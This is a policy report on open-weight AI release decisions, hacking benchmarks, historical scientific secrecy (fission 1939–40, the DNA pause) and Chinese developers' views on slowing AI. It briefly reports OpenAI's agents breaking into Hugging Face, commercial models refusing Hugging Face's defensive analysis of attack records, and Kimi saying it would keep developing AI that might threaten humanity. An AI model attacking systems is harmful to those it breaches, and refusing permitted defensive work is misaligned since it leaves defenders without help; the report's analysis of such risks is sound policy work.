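Moonshot chose a middle course between publishing everything and nothing with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company built the model by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning and found that hacking ability rose with this training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

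Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved | Weights public? |
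|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | Yes, since 4 November |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Yes |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who picks the strongest open model could use DeepSeek's, which already solved 85.7%, so Moonshot's 9.5-point reduction lowered the best score available to that attacker by only 4.8 points.

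Kimi K3 is behind the best closed models at hacking, despite its score of 81%. It solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test, which is evidently easier than the joint British and American test that NIST published. In the joint test, it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the leading closed models did so on 20 on average.

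Removing training data holds up better than teaching a model to refuse. AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford jointly found that it can resist malicious retraining more than ten times as well as defences that developers add afterwards. However, they filtered pretraining data, while Moonshot filtered data from later stages. An attacker who already has a model that solves 81% of the tasks may also see little need to restore its ability to solve the rest.

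By Maier's account, Moonshot stopped where it did because it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot made this a standing rule, the leaders' releases would limit how capable its own could be at hacking. If the leaders withheld their next strong hacking models, Moonshot would have to reduce its models' hacking ability further or wait. The leaders' restraint would then have some influence on an outside developer without any agreement. But so far the rule is only a sentence in a product launch, and nothing obliges Moonshot to repeat it or DeepSeek to adopt it.

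### Alibaba, Mistral and Amazon

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without publishing its weights and claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Bloomberg reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available for download, so withholding Qwen4-Max's weights probably did little to limit what the public could use. Alibaba may also have withheld them for purely commercial reasons rather than out of restraint, since a closed flagship lets it charge for access.

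Mistral published the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 in late October, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Neither release raised the overall capability of the best downloadable model, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still ahead of both.

The two releases matter more as fallbacks. By Raschka's figures for 3 December, Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the best open model would have been less than three months further behind. A refusal that covered only China, or only the West, would cause a modest delay at best.

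### Time for defenders

Supporters of withholding can answer that a modest delay is what defenders need. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools without safeguards.

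Commey's model gives a way to estimate how much such a window is worth. Let μ be the rate per year at which defenders who have early access finish their protection, and λ the rate at which skilled attackers obtain an equivalent model by other means, such as theft. If an open equivalent appears after τ years, the chance that a given defender finishes before either event is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

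Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so the average defender needs about five months and the average attacker about a year. A window of four to seven months then gives the defender a 50% to 63% chance. If the average defender needs two years, the chance drops to between 13% and 20%. A large software company is probably closer to the five-month case, and a hospital with old equipment and few technical staff is probably closer to the two-year case.

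The window also helps only defenders who can use the closed models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. The models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis by running Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the sensitive material inside the company.

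Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. With Commey's figures, skilled attackers would have a 39% chance of still lacking an equivalent after one year, compared with 50% for ordinary defenders. A release would therefore help ordinary defenders somewhat more than skilled attackers. Casual attackers, who can't steal or build a substitute, would gain nearly the full benefit.

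Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and open release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. Much depended on casual misuse, since permanent control was best in only 2.5% of cases when such misuse was low but in 38% when it was high.

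### Hardware and cost

Not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Moonshot recommended at least 64 chips working together for Kimi K3, which is the same size.

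This rules out an amateur with a home computer, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Others can rent access from any company that hosts the model. Hosting companies can monitor for misuse, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a corporate network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

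Smaller models further weaken the protection that hardware costs provide. DeepSeek published six small distilled models on the same day as R1, and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models OpenAI released in August 2025, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Hardware costs also keep small defenders from running large models, so the hospitals that need the most time to patch their systems get little direct help from a model as large as Kimi.

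### Research and independence

Open weights have benefits that access through a company's servers can't fully provide. Researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal workings, and AISI's team for studying model transparency relies on this for some of its work. Organisations can keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs, and avoid depending on a supplier that might raise its prices, change the model or withdraw it.

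If a few companies in the founder network refused to publish and everyone followed them, those companies would control access to the most capable AI. That would itself be a danger to governments and businesses outside the United States. But most of the benefits of open weights don't require the strongest model. A hospital that wants privacy or a researcher studying how models deceive can often use one that is a year old. The case for publishing is therefore weaker for the few models with new and dangerous skills than for open weights in general. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues for openness where developers can manage the risks responsibly.

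### Added risk over existing tools

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, experts broadly agreed by January 2025 that an open model's danger should be measured by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing tools. OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were already about as good, so the release added little risk.

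A standard based only on marginal risk can allow more risk with each release. If every developer may exceed the best existing open model by five points on a test of dangerous capabilities, ten releases can add 50 points without anyone breaking the rule. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore calls for an absolute limit as well. It describes publishing any model that could help an amateur make a weapon of mass destruction as irresponsible, whatever the benefits of openness. Applying such a limit would require testing models before release. Semafor reports that Amodei wants tests for all powerful models and thinks open ones are potentially riskier.

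The result also depends on which existing tools the model is compared with. Moonshot justified its release by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, but those have safeguards that their developers can enforce. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. An open model can be months behind a closed one in ability and still give an attacker more help. The British and American testers of Kimi K3 switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so the results don't show how much help an attacker could get from the versions on sale.

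## The fission physicists of 1939–40 and the colleagues who published

In 1939 a small group of physicists tried to keep research on nuclear chain reactions out of the journals, but a laboratory in Paris declined to join them. This was a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, and historians can follow it almost day by day because many of the letters and telegrams survive. A second attempt in 1940 worked much better.

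### Szilard's network

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build one. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), quotes Szilard's prediction that many people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction he proposed wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science.

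The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the idea much more plausible. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If the split releases ν new neutrons, and a fraction p of them split further nuclei, each fission causes on average

k = ν × p

more fissions. The reaction sustains itself if k is at least 1. With two neutrons per fission, half of them must split another nucleus, but with 3.5, 29% is enough. At the start of 1939 nobody had measured ν.

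Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who had earlier offered him the use of a particle accelerator for an experiment (Joliot 1937). Szilard warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, but said he was writing only as a precaution, to explain a cable he might send later. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot-Curie and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea of secrecy, and in mid-March they reported in Nature that fission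 releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who agreed to ask the journal to hold the papers. When the French report reached New York, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He argued that if the Columbia group stayed silent, the French would have to do the same, because otherwise the Columbia group could read French results while the French could not read theirs. His argument assumed that the French cared more about seeing Columbia's data than about being first.

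Szilard's friends now used their personal connections. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew Halban well, cabled him on 31 March and also cabled Patrick Blackett in Britain. Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac. They proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that editors delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

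Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to help, and Szilard's group expected Nature and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was possible or that secrecy would work, but he went along. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. John Tate, the editor of the Physical Review, could put anyone else who submitted a relevant paper in touch with Szilard's group. By early April, Szilard mainly needed the French to agree.

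### The decision in Paris

Around 5 April the Paris group cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's neutron research in February. Szilard answered that the report concerned delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect of fission, and asked again. Joliot-Curie replied that he favoured publishing immediately. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, blames a different leak, a letter that an American had sent to the Physical Review before everyone had joined the agreement.

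Weart, who drew on Joliot-Curie's papers and the recollections of his collaborators, found that the leak was only one of several reasons. The Paris physicists believed in open science. They thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and that they might have trouble raising money for it if someone else published first. They did not expect manuscripts circulating in four countries to stay out of German and Soviet hands. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

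On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. The condition was reasonable, but Joliot's own laboratory was the main one still missing from the agreement. Weart found that only Columbia had been running a comparable experiment that winter. The French thought they had more competitors than they did, so they were too afraid of losing the race.

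George Pegram, a senior physicist, made the decision at Columbia without knowing how many others had agreed to wait. He concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the journal printed the delayed papers. One of them, Szilard and Zinn's *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons* (1939), appeared on 15 April, a week before the second French paper.

### What readers did with the number

On 22 April Nature published the Paris group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. Physicists at Columbia had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction seem only barely possible. The true value is about 2.5, so the French figure was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It convinced many physicists.

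In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education about uranium, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson warned his government and began experiments. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries. He is less sure about the Soviet Union, where Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Academy of Sciences at about the same time.

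The timing is good evidence that the paper prompted these letters, but weaker evidence that Germany would have had no programme without it. German chemists had discovered fission, and the March papers had already shown that it releases neutrons. Full French cooperation might have gained a few months, or perhaps enough time for the war to make secrecy normal.

Soviet physicists also learned from the countries where Szilard had found support. The historian David Holloway told Kelly (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018) that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee in Britain, to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. Peierls had wondered whether to publish it. Zeldovich and Khariton arrived at about 10 kilograms, but the German invasion of June 1941 interrupted their work before they could publish.

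In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, another Soviet physicist, Maslov (1941), proposed military research on uranium and cited recent papers, most of them foreign. That April a reviewer at the Radium Institute (1941) considered related proposals and judged the practical use of fission a more or less distant prospect. Soviet scientists had good reason from the open literature to take a bomb seriously, but the people who would have to fund one were not yet convinced.

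### The withholding system of 1940

In July 1939 Szilard told Joliot-Curie that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up and physicists might still establish a "second line of defense". After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began to withhold their fission research. Journals in the United States, which was neutral, kept publishing such work. When Szilard raised the matter with the government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

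They had already begun to do so, one paper at a time. The results in question were now much closer to a working reactor or bomb.

| Result | Physicists | What happened to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor of uranium and carbon could probably work | Szilard | Withheld from February 1940 |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Herbert Anderson and Fermi | Withheld in spring 1940 |
| A reactor could make a new element that would also undergo fission | Louis Turner | Withheld from May 1940 |
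| Neutrons turn uranium into neptunium | Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson | Published on 15 June 1940 |
| Discovery of plutonium | Glenn Seaborg's group | Submitted in early 1941, published in April 1946 |

The carbon measurement probably mattered most. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result quiet, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard. Later in 1940 German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption themselves, got the wrong figure and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, but a published American figure would at least have given the Germans a reason to check their own.

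The neptunium paper slipped through because its authors had not seen what their work had to do with fission. Neptunium decays into plutonium, the new element that Turner had predicted, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and was writing to journal editors. Smyth describes the procedure:

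1. An editor who received a doubtful paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through the main committee's chairman.
2. Breit usually circulated it among the members of a subcommittee on uranium.
3. He told the editor whether to print it.

Physicists whose papers were withheld could still share them with a small circle of colleagues. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the physicists' public spirit. No law required anyone to take part, yet Smyth calls the system very successful.

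This arrangement required much less of each physicist than Szilard's had. Szilard's 1939 plan depended on every laboratory trusting distant competitors, but in 1940 an author could submit a paper as usual and leave the decision to the editor. Nearly all important American physics passed through Tate's office, and the request also came from an official scientific body. Breit recalled in Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975) that he left Szilard off his list of advisers because some colleagues were prejudiced against him.

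The promise of credit was kept. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how Tate cleared 18 withheld letters and articles for publication in 1946, after their authors had agreed. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Szilard had worried more about physicists who were not yet established, and suggested paying them extra for their silence.

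The system held partly because it was well designed, but the war also helped. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The German army was then overrunning France, and Halban and Kowarski escaped to England, so the laboratory that had refused in 1939 was no longer publishing. Most American physicists soon moved to war work, which left Breit's committee with hardly any papers to judge.

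### Flerov and the missing papers

The committee could keep results out of American journals, but readers could still notice that they had stopped appearing. In July 1940 the Physical Review printed a note by two Soviet physicists, Flerov and Petrjak (1940), who had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. The finding was important, but American physicists published no response. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the American physicist Herbert York, who heard from Kurchatov's former assistant Igor Golovin that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a secret project.

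Georgy Flerov was an air force lieutenant when he tried to catch up with the literature. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he found that foreign articles on uranium, once frequent, had vanished. The Linda Hall Library reports that nothing on fission had appeared in Britain, the United States or Germany for two years. He concluded that other countries were keeping the research secret because they were building a bomb, and he wrote to Kurchatov, to the official responsible for science and to Stalin.

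His reasoning works because an active field rarely goes quiet by chance. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in five chance of a secret programme, which is odds of 1 to 4. If total silence is 20 times as likely with such a programme as without one, the odds become 5 to 1, or 83%. Breit's committee let some harmless papers through, which should have weakened the signal. But the censorship was hardly a secret, since Time magazine reported that American scientific publications had adopted voluntary censorship and that the Physical Review had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

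Flerov was right, but his letters probably had less effect than popular accounts suggest. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw them. Holloway describes a more direct source, a British report that a bomb was feasible. A Soviet agent in London had obtained it, and it reached Moscow in October 1941. Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled Soviet intelligence, seems to have suspected a trap, and nobody acted on it. Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence arrived, some of it about German work.

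Flerov could infer from the absence of fission papers only that a programme existed. He could not learn from it that carbon was a good moderator, a possibility Soviet physicists did not at first seriously consider. Withholding papers still protected the methods, even after it had revealed the project.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists tried a different kind of restraint in 1974. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists published a letter in Science, Nature and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from cancer-causing viruses. Nobody is known to have broken the pause, which lasted until February 1975, when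 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of it with safety precautions graded by risk.

Laboratories in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had not signed the letter, and neither had drug companies, but they had several reasons to comply. The pause covered only some experiments and would clearly be short. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique, signed the letter and were giving up the largest head start by waiting. Cohen also supplied other laboratories with a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, and made recipients accept limits on its use.

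Funders gave the request more force. Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists to observe the pause. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research, and its 1976 guidelines made safety precautions a condition of its grants. The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money, but most said they would follow them.

Journals carried the request to the whole field within days. They also discouraged cheating, because a biologist could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it. In 1939 Szilard wanted to prevent publication itself, so a laboratory that published anyway gained credit for it.

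### From university laboratories to companies

The fission physicists held back papers but continued the research. Szilard campaigned for government money to build a reactor while asking colleagues not to publish. The physicists' success in 1940 is evidence that a group can keep methods from a rival while racing it, but it offers little support for the idea that competitors will slow their own work. The recombinant DNA pause is a closer parallel to slowing AI training, but it postponed only a few kinds of experiment for seven months, in a field with almost no products to sell.

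A scientist who waits to publish mainly risks losing credit, which Breit could protect by recording a date. An AI company that waits can lose customers, revenue and staff, and it can't recover them by publishing its results later. AI developers can also post their weights online without going through an editor like Tate, and none of the leading companies depends on a single public funder as American biologists did.

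Silence is also harder to interpret in business. Physicists normally published everything, so a gap stood out. Because companies routinely keep their methods secret, a competitor would learn little from one more unpublished paper. Rivals would learn more if a developer that normally releases a model every few months stopped, though they might still not know why.

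## Chinese developers: what they say, what binds them and what they do

Joliot-Curie gave Szilard his reasons for refusing, but few heads of Chinese AI companies have replied in public to the American lab heads. Ministries, government advisers and state newspapers have spoken instead, and none of them trains a frontier model. The sceptic's claim that Chinese developers will not hold back therefore has to be tested against what company heads have said on other occasions, the rules they work under and how they behave.

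### The ministries' replies

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun took a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. According to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, Guo said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance.

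Foreign newspapers reported this as a rejection of the slowdown. The News International ran the headline *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), but according to the article, the ministry was objecting to Amodei's demand for continued limits on chip sales. In the remarks quoted, Guo takes no position on whether developers should train more slowly. He spoke only days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump that was expected to cover AI, which was a good reason not to commit China either way.

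It is less certain that the commerce ministry replied to Amodei. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports, citing the Global Times, that the ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But ChinaTechNews's *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which also summarises Global Times coverage, says the ministry was answering American accusations of distillation. The second account fits better with the ministry's other statements that month, which were about distillation.

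Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a commentary from a nationalist news site, quotes a third official remark, in which another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, rejected distortions of fact and smears against China. Mao spoke on 11 September, the day before Amodei published his essay, so the remark was not a reply to it. Mao was apparently referring to an earlier Anthropic report on activities linked to China.

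Guancha also reports that on 13 September Trump opposed slowing down AI, arguing that America was ahead and that whoever wins AI wins. That week, he rejected a slowdown more plainly than the Chinese government did.

### State advisers in Hong Kong

The clearest Chinese rejection of US calls to slow frontier research came on 2 December, at an international forum on AI governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Amodei and Altman had each published an essay two days earlier. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

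Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the forum that "Development is paramount". He argued that China should not restrict AI because of one worry or another, and that regulators should concentrate on making systems trustworthy. He would, however, restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post's account.

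That exception covers much of what worries Amodei, whose proposed speed limit applies to AI that improves itself. Gao and Amodei disagree largely about timing. Gao would act against particular systems once they have a dangerous property, while Amodei wants developers to slow down before they know whether a system has one. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If so, Gao's approach may take effect too late.

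Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He took civil aviation as his model, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and wanted the law to require companies to report accidents.

The comparison supports more restraint than Gong may have intended. Aviation regulators approve each type of aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground a whole fleet. China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, after two crashes and before investigators had established a common cause. An AI regulator with similar powers would resemble the American safety body that Amodei proposes, which could block unsafe jumps in capability. The main difference is that aviation rules cover finished aircraft, while Amodei also wants limits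 on research inside the company.

None of these men sets Chinese policy, and their remarks do not commit any developer. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026), the report on the forum by the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention the argument about a slowdown. It leads with Harry Shum, the chair of the host university's council, who called for turning general principles into clear laws, responsibilities and working standards. If the government had wanted to announce a refusal in Hong Kong, Xinhua would probably have reported it.

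### What company heads have said

Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, answered the American lab heads directly. According to 快科技's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a trade report of 8 October, he said that people in China probably feel the risks of AI much less strongly than people in the American industry. In his view, Chinese developers must first catch up, because only a company with advanced enough technology can see the dangers at the frontier. Once they have caught up, he expects them to judge the risks as the American leaders do.

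Xu's prediction that restraint would come later can be checked. If Chinese developers are three to nine months behind, they should match September's best public models between mid-December 2026 and mid-June 2027. Xu's argument implies that their heads should then start to sound like Amodei. It might take longer, because Amodei was alarmed partly by what unreleased models were doing inside his company, and Chinese models are further behind in hacking than in most other fields.

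His argument has two weaknesses. First, a developer can learn about the danger without building a dangerous system, by studying other companies' accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Second, if "catch up first" means matching the leaders, it could justify developing at full speed for as long as the leaders keep advancing. If it means reaching a fixed level, Chinese companies will get there soon. Huawei also profits from the advice, because it sells AI chips to the companies that are trying to catch up.

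Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, has gone further than any of the American lab heads in calling for limits on AI. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the statement. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but nobody from the leadership of any of the three.

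Zhang's signature shows that a Chinese chief executive can publicly support a halt, but it is much weaker evidence of what Zhipu will do. The statement sets no date and requires nothing of a company whose models are well short of superintelligence, and Zhipu has since published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The institute notes that Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks, but that the company doesn't discuss them in its official communications.

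The institute found no statement by Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek about catastrophic risk. His published interviews, from 2023 and 2024, deal mainly with chips, talent and open research. His silence is only weak evidence of indifference, because he rarely speaks in public, and Reuters reported in January 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval.

The institute found that Alibaba's leaders rarely engage with the subject. But its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence at the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025. The last stage was AI that improves itself, a process Amodei wants to limit, and Wu presented it as a goal for Alibaba to invest in.

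At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said he had asked his company's model, Kimi, whether it would continue to develop advanced AI that might threaten humanity. Kimi answered that it would, because stopping would limit what human civilisation could achieve. Yang agreed, and added that developers should control the risks along the way. This is close to Gao's position, although ten months later Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model.

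Yan Junjie, who founded MiniMax, has spoken about a different danger, that one company or a small group might monopolise AI. In a speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, he argued that this would not happen, partly because developers want their models to behave in different ways. His argument doesn't show whether he thinks anyone might lose control of AI.

None of the six has publicly promised to slow down, so the sceptic's premise fairly describes their present plans, though it describes their beliefs less well. Zhang has endorsed a conditional ban, Yang acknowledges the danger but wants to continue, and there is hardly any evidence of what Liang believes.

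### Researchers and engineers

DeepSeek's employees have been more forthcoming than its founder. Chen Deli, one of its researchers, told a state-backed conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because it would take people's jobs.

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, Liu Shengyu, another DeepSeek researcher, published a blog post that spread widely. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match him at it within a year. He wrote that he continues anyway because, if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would still develop and end his career (translated in Irene Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). Sceptics make the same argument against American restraint.

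Liu also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. He compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Amodei has used the same history to argue that America has to stay ahead. Each man thinks the other side must not get the most advanced AI first. This is the high-enmity case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which even a leader with a clear advantage takes large risks. Liu is one engineer, but Zhang found that readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly agreed with him. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it.

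Chinese specialists in AI safety sound quite different from the developers. In 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Xue Lan co-authored an article in Science on extreme risks from AI with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They wrote that governments should be ready to halt the development of a model that shows worrying capabilities. Yi Zeng, who runs an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, was one of the seven experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index.

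Some of these specialists also test models. In July 2025 the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory then tested Chinese and Western models for dangers including help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, deception and self-replication. It concluded that none had crossed its red lines, though several had reached the level at which it recommends stronger safeguards. China therefore has people who can measure the dangers Amodei describes, but they mostly work outside the leading companies and cannot stop a release.

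### What the rules cover

Chinese developers work under stricter rules than most of their American competitors, but the enforced rules deal mainly with the content models produce for the public. The most important are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company generally has to assess a chatbot's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

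Registration includes a kind of safety test. A technical standard calls for the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering illegal political content, discrimination, privacy and similar subjects. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Officials can run their own tests before they approve the service. DeepSeek helped draft the current version of the standard. The Future of Life Institute describes the standard as voluntary and says it does not cover frontier risks, but companies have good reason to follow it because regulators use it to judge applications.

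Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that finds illegal content after launch to remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Deepfake rules from the same year add similar duties. California's SB 53, by comparison, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. These incidents include injuries caused by stolen weights or a loss of control, and models that deceive their developers in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. China's reporting system is older, but California's covers more of the dangers behind the call for a slowdown.

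The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could train a model far beyond the frontier and use it for its own research without registering anything, even though a slowdown would have to limit this activity.

Other Chinese documents do cover catastrophic risk, but nobody enforces them.

| Document | Covers loss of control? | Covers weapons? | Force |
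|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | No | Only as illegal content | Binding; the internet regulator enforces them |
| Rules on deepfakes (2023) | No | No | Binding; the internet regulator enforces them |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Guidance |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Yes, if the company judges the risk severe | Yes, on the same condition | Voluntary |
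| Chinese industry's AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Only in general terms | Only in general terms | Voluntary |

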